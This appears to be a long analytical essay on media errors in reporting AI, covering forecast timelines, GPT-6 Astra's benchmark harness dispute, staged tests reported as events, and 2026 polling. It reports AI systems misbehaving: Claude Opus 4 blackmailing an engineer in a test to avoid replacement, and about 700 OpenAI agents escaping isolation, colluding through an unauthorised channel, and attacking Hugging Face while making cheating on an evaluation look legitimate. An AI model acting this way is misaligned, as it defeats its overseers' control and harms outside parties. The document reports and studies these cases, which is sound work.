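*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), written a year after AI 2027 appeared, found that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had pushed their AGI dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. In November, after METR's report, the group said that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system able to take over AI research, would probably arrive in 2027. Its members also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to posts quoted by thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Someone who read only the January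 headlines would have thought that the group was still pushing its dates back.

*The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), a commentary in Singapore's *The Business Times*, misstated the size of the November update. It said the group had brought its timeline forward by five months. The group had written that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland's forecast had moved by about three years. The commentary also left out that the group's forecast for 2027 assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Without this condition, the outcome looks inevitable to readers. A forecast that depends on companies carrying on as before is partly an argument for making them stop, and the group was calling for a pause.

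The Business Times quoted in full Lifland's most alarming remark, that he was "very worried" that humanity might no longer be in control of its future "within 3-12 months". The first reply on X that thezvi reproduces, "3 months would be wild," mentions only the shortest time in that range.

### Does the coverage make AGI seem too close?

A story that says experts expect AGI in 2027 makes it seem closer than most experts think it is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. The people who name 2027 are a much smaller group, and they tend to know one another. Mother Jones opened its article with alarming quotations from Kokotajlo, from Paul Christiano, a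 member of OpenAI's board, and from Ajeya Cotra of METR. It then reported that Christiano and Cotra are married and that even among people who fear AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months, which helped readers judge how typical the quotations were. Thezvi, who is alarmed himself, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

The gap between 2027 and 2050 is partly due to the forecasts being about different events. An AI could take over research inside one company years before a product on sale outperforms professionals in every office job at an acceptable price, and even longer before a panel agrees that it does. But different definitions don't explain the whole gap. The institute's panel considered something close to the automation of all white-collar work, and its figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, while the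 AI Futures Project gives at least 35% before 2028.

The panel may well be underestimating the speed of progress. It answered in the spring, before METR's report on Anthropic. Its median forecast for the longest time horizon that any model would reach at 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May, three days before it closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had therefore happened before the survey closed. This is a reason not to treat the panel's date as the safe, sober one, though it doesn't show that the experts are wrong about 2050, because software tests are much narrower than the economy. The AI Futures Project has a different weakness. Its central dates moved back by years and then forward by years within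 about twelve months, so a reporter who quotes the latest one should expect it to change again.

These errors don't all push in the same direction. "Experts expect AGI in 2050" makes AGI sound more likely by that date than the panel thought, while the January headlines about a postponed apocalypse offered reassurance that the forecasters had not given. Nobody appears to have counted how often news stories name early or late dates, so it isn't known which kind of error is more common. Certainty about either an early or a late date would be a mistake, and the Future of Life Institute's list of myths includes both. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a story that attributes a single year to "experts" leaves out both.

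## Errors about what a system is and what it did

Reports about existing systems should be easier to get right than forecasts, because reporters can usually check them against a paper, a test result or an incident report. They still describe systems as more general than they are and present staged tests as real events. In July 2026 AI agents attacked a real company, and much of the argument since then has been about which words describe the attack accurately.

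### One word for chatbots and AGI

In *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, an article for the journalism website Nieman Lab, Jonas Kaiser blames the word "AI" itself. He argues that reporters use it for both AGI and generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or pictures). His chart of American coverage from November 2020 to November 2023 shows they usually wrote just "AI". Readers then fill in the meaning from decades of films. He notes that only 18% of Americans had used a language model such as ChatGPT, while more than half were concerned about "AI".

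The chart only shows word counts, though, not what readers understood by the words. People can worry about AI in hiring or policing without using ChatGPT, so the gap between the two percentages is weak evidence of confusion. An article with "AI" in the headline and "ChatGPT" in the first line probably misleads nobody. The harm comes when an article applies a fact about one kind of system to another, for example when a story about a homework chatbot includes a warning that "AI" could end humanity without explaining that the warning concerns future systems.

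Kaiser would like reporters to write "generative AI" or "artificial general intelligence" instead. That advice worked better in 2023 than it does now. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on generative models, but a reader who thinks "generative AI" means a chatbot writing essays would learn little about them from that term.

### GPT-6 Astra and the 99.9% score

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, some news outlets announced in headlines that AGI had arrived. The evidence was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on whether a player finishes and how few actions they take, so it isn't the share of games solved.

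The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, ran Astra in two harnesses. A harness is software that controls what tools a model can use and what information carries over from one step to the next. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries over only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each reasoning setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers.

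| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, but Astra did not. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the benchmark that even solving it would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. ARC Prize's post on Astra called the result a major milestone and added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

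Reporters who presented the score as ARC Prize's verdict on AGI therefore misstated its source. Those who attributed the claim to OpenAI were accurate, while those who stated it as fact took a side in the dispute over definitions. The mistake was easy to make from OpenAI's launch page, which quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. He was praising the model's progress, but a hurried reader could take that as support for the claim about AGI.

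The most widely repeated comparison was also wrong. Reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives Astra's score on the Standard harness as 62.7%, which makes the improvement about eightfold instead of nearly thirteenfold. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake.

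The draft that OpenAI sent reporters under embargo gave 98.6%, which matches the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, but the published page gave 99.99%. Fortune compared saved copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed five other results after publication.

But The Next Web's headline overcorrects. Astra chose the moves in both harnesses, and the adapter uses features that any developer can switch on. Before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that Sol had scored badly largely because the official harness did not preserve its reasoning. A model that loses its reasoning after every move is at an obvious disadvantage, and few customers would choose to run one that way. Neither score is the "real" one, so a reporter should give both and explain the difference. Buntz (2026) did most of this in a launch-day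 headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

A large jump on one benchmark does not mean that a system has improved at everything. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into an index, initially gave Astra 61 points, the same as the model it replaced, according to The Next Web. The index changed soon afterwards, so the tie is not conclusive, but a reader who saw only the ARC-AGI-3 score would hardly have expected one.

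### "Autocomplete machines"

Some writers who object to exaggeration make the opposite mistake. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli calls AI companies' products "autocomplete machines". The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote shortly after the Hugging Face attack that all a language model does is "generate reasonable next tokens", a token being a word or part of one. According to Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient*, agents are just "running tool calls in a loop".

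The last two are fair descriptions of the mechanism. A language model produces its output one token at a time, and a harness turns some of that output into commands. But knowing this doesn't tell anyone how capable the system is, just as knowing that a chess program only outputs moves doesn't tell anyone how good the moves are. "Autocomplete" suggests a phone finishing a text message, whereas Astra, on games it had not seen before, devised a compact notation for tracking rules and plans. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote its own maze solver and then extended it to deal with guards and moving patrols.

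Newport's explanation of the harness is useful because it helps readers understand how a program that produces text can break into a computer. His conclusion that "nothing fundamentally surprising or scary happened" became harder to defend a month later, when investigators reported that hundreds of agents had divided up work among themselves for days and reached goals that none could have reached alone.

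Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, goes further and claims that AI cannot "take independent actions". This is true in the sense that people build and start the agents, as they do every machine, but false if he means that a person chooses each step. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Someone who believed Higgins might reasonably conclude that an agent needs no more supervision than ordinary software.

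### Tests and thought experiments reported as events

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about programs that negotiate. Two programs had to divide books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each of them. When the researchers let the programs practise against each other, their sentences drifted from English into strings such as "to me to me to me", because the scoring rewarded good deals but not readable English. The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep the language closer to English.

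By the end of July, news sites in several countries were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language, and some said the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. Fact-checkers and other journalists then published corrections. The strange language and the decision to stop it were real, but reporters had invented the reason for that decision, and the story about danger depended on it.

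The error in the American drone story of 2023 came from the source. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was responsible for AI testing in the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that when its operator told it not to attack, it killed the operator, and when it learned not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. The society published a summary of his talk under the subheading "AI – is Skynet here already?", and Vice and other outlets reported that a drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test.

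The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. On 2 June the society added a statement from Hamilton that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible. Vice changed its headline. The reporters had repeated what a senior officer appeared to have said, but they presented it as a test result without seeing a document or asking the Air Force for one. A thought experiment can illustrate how a badly chosen goal might lead to disaster, but it isn't evidence that any system has behaved that way.

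The blackmail stories of 2025, unlike the drone story, were about a real test. Anthropic reported it that May in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's researchers had told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as sharing its values. The researchers had deliberately left it few options besides blackmail and accepting replacement. When it had more options, it preferred milder methods, such as pleading with managers.

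Many headlines said that Claude turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline, but no real engineer was threatened. The articles usually explained that the company involved was fictional, so editors had little to retract, but the explanation tended to disappear as people repeated the story. It was also a mistake to treat the result as peculiar to Claude. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June, models from several other companies also resorted to blackmail in similar scenarios. Anthropic stated in the study that it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

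These three stories often appear together as examples of false alarms about AI, but they differ a good deal as evidence. Nobody ever ran the drone scenario, even in a simulation, whereas Claude did write the threats.

A sceptical review of such experiments (Internet Governance Project, 2026) found that evidence of autonomous behaviour "disappears" once researchers disclose the training and instructions, and concluded that journalists should not draw conclusions about autonomy from second-hand accounts of tests. This is good advice because instructions can change what a result means, as the instruction to finish at any cost does in the imaginary shutdown test described earlier. But disclosure doesn't always explain a result away. The emails gave Claude something to threaten the engineer with, but they don't explain why it made the threat, since nobody told it to.

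Real events can also be mistaken for staged ones. In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticises a robotics professor who had suggested to the newspaper Dagens Nyheter that the attack on Hugging Face might be a publicity stunt by OpenAI. After Haggstrom wrote about this, several people, including a computer scientist, wrote to him to defend the idea. But a company can profit from an embarrassing event without having staged it. Hugging Face had reported the break-in a week before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, and outside investigators later read more than a thousand records of what the agents did.

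### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit known software flaws. The company had relaxed the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking. It meant to keep them isolated from the internet, but some gained access and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but it found no sign of changes to the models it hosts for the public.

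OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July. The same day, Fortune (2026) reported the company's explanation that the models had correctly worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test. In an Associated Press report that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University compared the agent to a student who breaks into the teacher's house and steals the answer key.

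Five weeks later, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their findings from the agents' records. Some of these differed considerably from the first reports.

| | First reports, 21–22 July | Investigators' findings, 26–27 August |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "two models", "one of its models" or "an agent" | about 1,200 agents in contact with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack |
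| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | mainly the unreleased model, with Sol responsible for roughly 5% of the activity |
| Apparent aim | to steal the answers to the test | mainly to learn how the scoring program worked |

Some of the numbers in the first row are compatible, because one model can run as many separate agents, just as one program can run on many computers. "Two models" was therefore correct, but a reader of the July stories would probably have imagined a single clever machine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other but sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. The distinction matters for judging the risk because a safeguard against one misbehaving agent may fail against hundreds that share what they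 learn.

Because of accidental faults in the test, many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the intended way. Within hours they found another way to produce the right answers. According to METR, the agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answers. They then spent most of their joint effort making the cheating look legitimate, and the attack grew out of that work. A better comparison than the answer-key story would be students who already have the answers and break into the examiner's office to find out how the examiner detects cheating.

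In July, reporters took the story of the stolen answers from OpenAI's first account, which was more incomplete than false. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the search for specific solutions as one of several reasons the agents had for joining. The reports became errors only when people kept repeating them after August.

News stories about METR's findings should mention their limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and covered events from 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI tools to go through the records, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators inferred motives largely from the reasoning that agents wrote down as they worked, so METR wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning about the scoring program.

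SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* kept the word "seemed" and correctly used the larger number for the cheating, not the attack. Defense One (2026) reworded the finding more loosely, as an attempt to understand how to get the highest possible score, but went on to mention the efforts to fool the scoring program. Before the findings, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described a "nightmare scenario" in which a swarm of agents attacks banks and hospitals and may be too powerful to stop. Axios presented this as a scenario, but a quick reader could easily confuse it with what the investigators found.

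Dates also became confused. A summary of Olson (2026) in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* dates the attacks on Hugging Face to between May and late July. METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

The system behind the hacks ran with relaxed safeguards and was not the ChatGPT that people use at home. In a statement after the hacks, quoted by Defense One, OpenAI said that a model's tendency to compromise other systems can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. That is the company's own figure, but a report that left out the relaxed safeguards would mislead readers about ChatGPT.

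### Is "rogue" the wrong word?

Much of the press said that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Fortune published Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner found the same phrase at Deutsche Welle, while the Austrian broadcaster ORF described an AI that "breaks out". The New York Times wrote of bots "independently spearheading a cyberattack", in a passage that Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* quotes as typical.

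Scientific American published opposing views on whether OpenAI's agent had run amok. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* said that it "ran amok". In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the security expert Alan Woodward disagreed, saying, "Was this really running amok? No." He said that the agent had done what it was asked and had cheated to do it.

Woodward objects to "rogue" because it suggests rebellion or malice. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, drew a comparison for Live Science with a dog told to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open. If the dog runs to the park and comes back with someone else's ball, its owner has underestimated how literally it would take the command.

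Haggstrom accepts Buckley's account of the facts but thinks "didn't go rogue" is deeply misleading, because people hear it as "no need to worry". In the field's classic thought experiment, an AI destroys the world to make paperclips without ever departing from the goal its makers gave it. The *War Games* article, by a technology law scholar, makes much the same point about machines that pursue a fixed objective without limits, yet concludes that agents "don't go rogue". Haggstrom and the scholar agree about the danger but disagree about what readers will take "rogue" to mean, and nobody in the dispute cites an experiment on readers.

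The claim that the agents merely followed orders is harder to defend. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that the system had "followed specific instructions". But METR's records include agents that recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model developed malicious goals. PBS defined going rogue more loosely, as taking actions that the agents' instructions don't explicitly set out, which would include opening a file the instructions didn't mention.

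Other critics focus more on blame than on psychology. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the rogue story a "convenient framing" in an interview the institute publicised, saying it lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering. Eryk Salvaggio also rejects the "rogue AI" headlines in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) argues that human responsibility fades if the public believes agents are autonomous. Reporters may have taken the framing from OpenAI. According to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, most national outlets followed the company's press release, which the researcher Johannes Klingebiel blamed on deadlines.

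A company can be to blame for something its product did without instructions, though Khlaaf is right that a story about a clever machine can distract from questions about who left it unsupervised. The owner in Buckley's comparison is still responsible even though the dog chose the route, and Hobbhahn, who accepts the word "rogue", also insists that whoever builds an AI must be able to contain it. Denying that the system acted autonomously can hide part of OpenAI's failure, because OpenAI failed to contain autonomous behaviour. Ahmed's own column includes a case from Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code. The institute said this happened "without specific prompting".

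The dispute intensified on 29 August, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the incident as the rise and fall of three "secret AI civilizations". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called this "dangerously misleading". The word "civilization" does suggest culture and a shared life, which message boards and a division of labour don't establish.

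In reply to such complaints, Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues for human terms on practical grounds. Agents persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks for the group, and some argued or refused to cooperate. Someone who thinks of them as roughly human-like would find this less surprising than someone who thinks of them as text predictors. He points out that people say Amazon "wants" something without believing that the company has feelings. The comparison works well for predicting what agents will do, but readers know that Amazon isn't a person and may be less sure about a machine that talks.

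A ban on all language that attributes thought or independent action to AI would make the incident very hard to report. Navaroli quotes a recent Associated Press warning that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", and Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, count it as a mistake to describe AI as acting without human supervision. But in July 2026 the agents did act without human supervision, and METR's report uses many words such as "believed" and "motivated" because stealing answers and studying the scoring program differ in aim.

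Some agency words need much less evidence than others. "Broke into" and "escaped" describe events that OpenAI has confirmed, and "escaped" doesn't imply a desire for freedom, since gas can escape from a pipe. "Tried to learn how the scoring worked" describes an aim, which investigators can test against what the agents did and wrote. "Was desperate to get out" describes a feeling, which nothing in the records could establish. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the message board. METR's statement that agents "expressed" excitement is accurate whether or not they felt any, because it describes what they wrote.

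"Wanted" and "rogue" fall in between, and whether they mislead depends on the rest of the story. "Went rogue" is unlikely to mislead if a report explains that OpenAI told its agents to pass a hacking test, and that hundreds of them attacked another company that was not part of the test. Readers may imagine a revolt if the story leaves this out. Both words are wrong for the 2023 drone, which never existed. Reporters can also describe how often a system exceeds its instructions. OpenAI later built a test in which models face difficult or impossible tasks, and reported that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time.

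## What coverage does to public opinion

The people who disagree about whether "rogue" misleads readers have cited no experiments on readers. Researchers have tested some other claims about how AI coverage affects its audience, including the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's current harms.

### Do extinction headlines distract people from present harms?

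In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of Nature complained about talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, the Washington Post quoted critics who thought people worried about extinction were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

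One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they then asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

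| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
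| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The values in the table are adjusted for the number of tests, because dozens of tests will produce a few low p-values by chance.

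The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Nearly all the ratings of present harms rose too, though only one rise was clearly more than chance. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms.

The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the third experiment, which was larger and used the same scale, found a slight rise. Its unadjusted p-value suggests that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

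The University of Zurich's press release for this research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, slightly overstates the findings. "More likely" would have been a safer description than "more alarming", because participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones but rated the impact of the two about equally. The likelihood question also covered only the next ten years, so someone who feared extinction in 2050 could have given it a low rating.

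The experiments also measured only the immediate effect of reading five headlines once. Someone who reads such headlines every day might react differently. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. The results are still strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction hypothesis, in which a reader who starts to worry about extinction stops worrying about bias.

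### Newspaper space and political attention

A reader can worry about two problems at once, but an editor with room for one AI story has to choose, as does a parliamentary committee with limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, regulators and the public agenda as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

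*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this kind of argument into steps. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did bring in money, the money would not necessarily make anyone neglect present harms. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from those harms by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation, but this supports the distraction hypothesis only if talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

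Research on agenda-setting could help to show how coverage affects public opinion. Its central idea is that news coverage has more influence on which subjects people think about than on what they think about them. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. A search found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, of which 74 were about it. Three coders read these 74 and found that 11 argued about long-term or existential risks, 31 argued about concrete near-term risks, and 32 had no central argument about risk.

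After ChatGPT appeared, the number of opinion pieces about near-term risks rose faster than the number about long-term risks, the opposite of what one would expect if extinction had displaced present harms. But the sample is small, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11 pieces on long-term risk. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces. Politicians wrote 14, none of them about long-term risk, so in Sweden at least there was little sign that extinction dominated political debate.

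The study did not measure public opinion, so it can't show whether Swedish newspapers influenced what readers thought about AI. Bruinsma and colleagues rely for that link on earlier research by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that Swedes tended to consider an issue more important after traditional news media covered it more, but found no such effect for issues that received little coverage. In the 27-country count, which ended in October 2024, only about one AI article in 36 mentioned an existential risk. If the Swedish pattern holds elsewhere, that may have been too little to make extinction a public priority.

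### Asking the same people twice

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of the risk, has tested how news articles and videos affect people's views. In April 2023 it recruited seven groups of 50 Americans through Prolific and gave each group one item from the Economist, CNBC, CNN, Time (two articles) or Fox News (an article and a video). Before and after seeing it, participants named three events that could cause human extinction, estimated a probability of extinction and rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10.

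Every item raised both the average probability and the average level of concern. Yudkowsky's article in Time raised the average probability the most, by 11 points, while the other Time article raised it by about 4. Average concern rose by 1.5 points after the Economist and CNN items and by 0.7 after the Fox News video. In the Economist group, 52% gave AI more prominence in their second list of events, compared with around 30% in the Fox News groups.

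These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the news. Someone who lists three threats to humanity, reads an article about AI killing everyone, and then gets the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers want. AI is also fresh in her mind, so she may add it to her list even if the article didn't persuade her. The 52% is also the share of people who moved towards AI, without subtracting those who moved away from it, so even people who answered carelessly both times would push the figure up.

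The Observatory had no control group that answered the questions twice with an unrelated article in between, so it could not tell how much of the change came from the procedure. It also measured only short-term effects, a limitation it acknowledges.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) has the same weakness. After a talk and a two-sided conversation at a Harvard book event, the audience's median estimate of the risk if people develop advanced AI unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Those who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. But an audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical of the public. The machine-learning researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% for outcomes as bad as extinction.

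The Observatory also suggested that trusted outlets persuade people more. In each group that read or watched an item from the Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, over 80% of participants expressed some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. However, with groups of 50, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The items also differed in length, argument and the people they quoted, and seven items are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

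### How many people think of AI without a prompt

The lists that participants wrote before they saw any news are more useful, because nothing in the survey had yet suggested AI to them. The share who named AI rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory called this "a growth of 178 percent", which is wrong. The second figure is 178% *of* the first, so the growth was 78%. A reporter could avoid this error by giving only the two percentages.

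The Existential Risk Observatory has since repeated the question, in which participants name the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The answers "robots" and "computers" count as naming AI, but "technology" does not. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the whole series. The margins of error below assume 300 participants in each round.

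| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points |
| 2026, after that summer's AI hacks | 34% | ±5 points |

The margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. For the latest figure, that is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300), or about 0.054 (5.4 percentage points). The margin for a difference between two rounds is larger. The rise from 24% to 34% is 10 points, give or take 7, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance.

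The Observatory also claimed in its headline that "the curve is steepening". The share rose by 9 points in the 20 months to December 2025 and then by 10 points in less than a year, which looks faster. But the true size of the latest rise could be anything from 3 to 17 points, and at the lower end there would be no acceleration. The Observatory calls this conclusion speculative in the post itself.

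The phrase "34% of the US public" is also too strong, because the respondents were English-speaking Prolific volunteers. "Aware" is the wrong word too, because someone who has read a lot about AI risk but thinks that nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are all more likely to cause extinction would count as unaware. The post acknowledges that the 34% is not very meaningful by itself and puts more weight on the trend, which is sensible as long as the same kinds of people answered each time.

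The author suspects that faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer", along with the media attention it received, caused the rise. The trend can't show that news coverage was a cause, because all of these happened together while millions of people were also using the systems themselves. Most people could have heard about the hacks only through the news, so coverage probably contributed by passing on the facts. But the series doesn't show whether the alarming tone of some stories had any effect beyond what dull, accurate reports would have had.

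### Polls during the news wave of September 2026

People are much more likely to express concern when a pollster mentions the danger first. Public First, a research firm in London, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity: 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

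In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The words "could" and "potentially" make that statement easier to agree with. The polls don't contradict the Observatory's 34%, because its participants had to think of AI themselves and rank it among the top three dangers.

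Several outlets overstated the Politico result or got its figures wrong. Landymore (2026) was headlined *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although the published answers were about the level of risk and the most common of the three was "moderate". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) likewise reported an estimate of risk as fear. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), was accurate, but the line beneath it said that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk, when that share saw *at least* a moderate one. In Turkey, Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* put the moderate group at a third, which doesn't fit the total of 63%.

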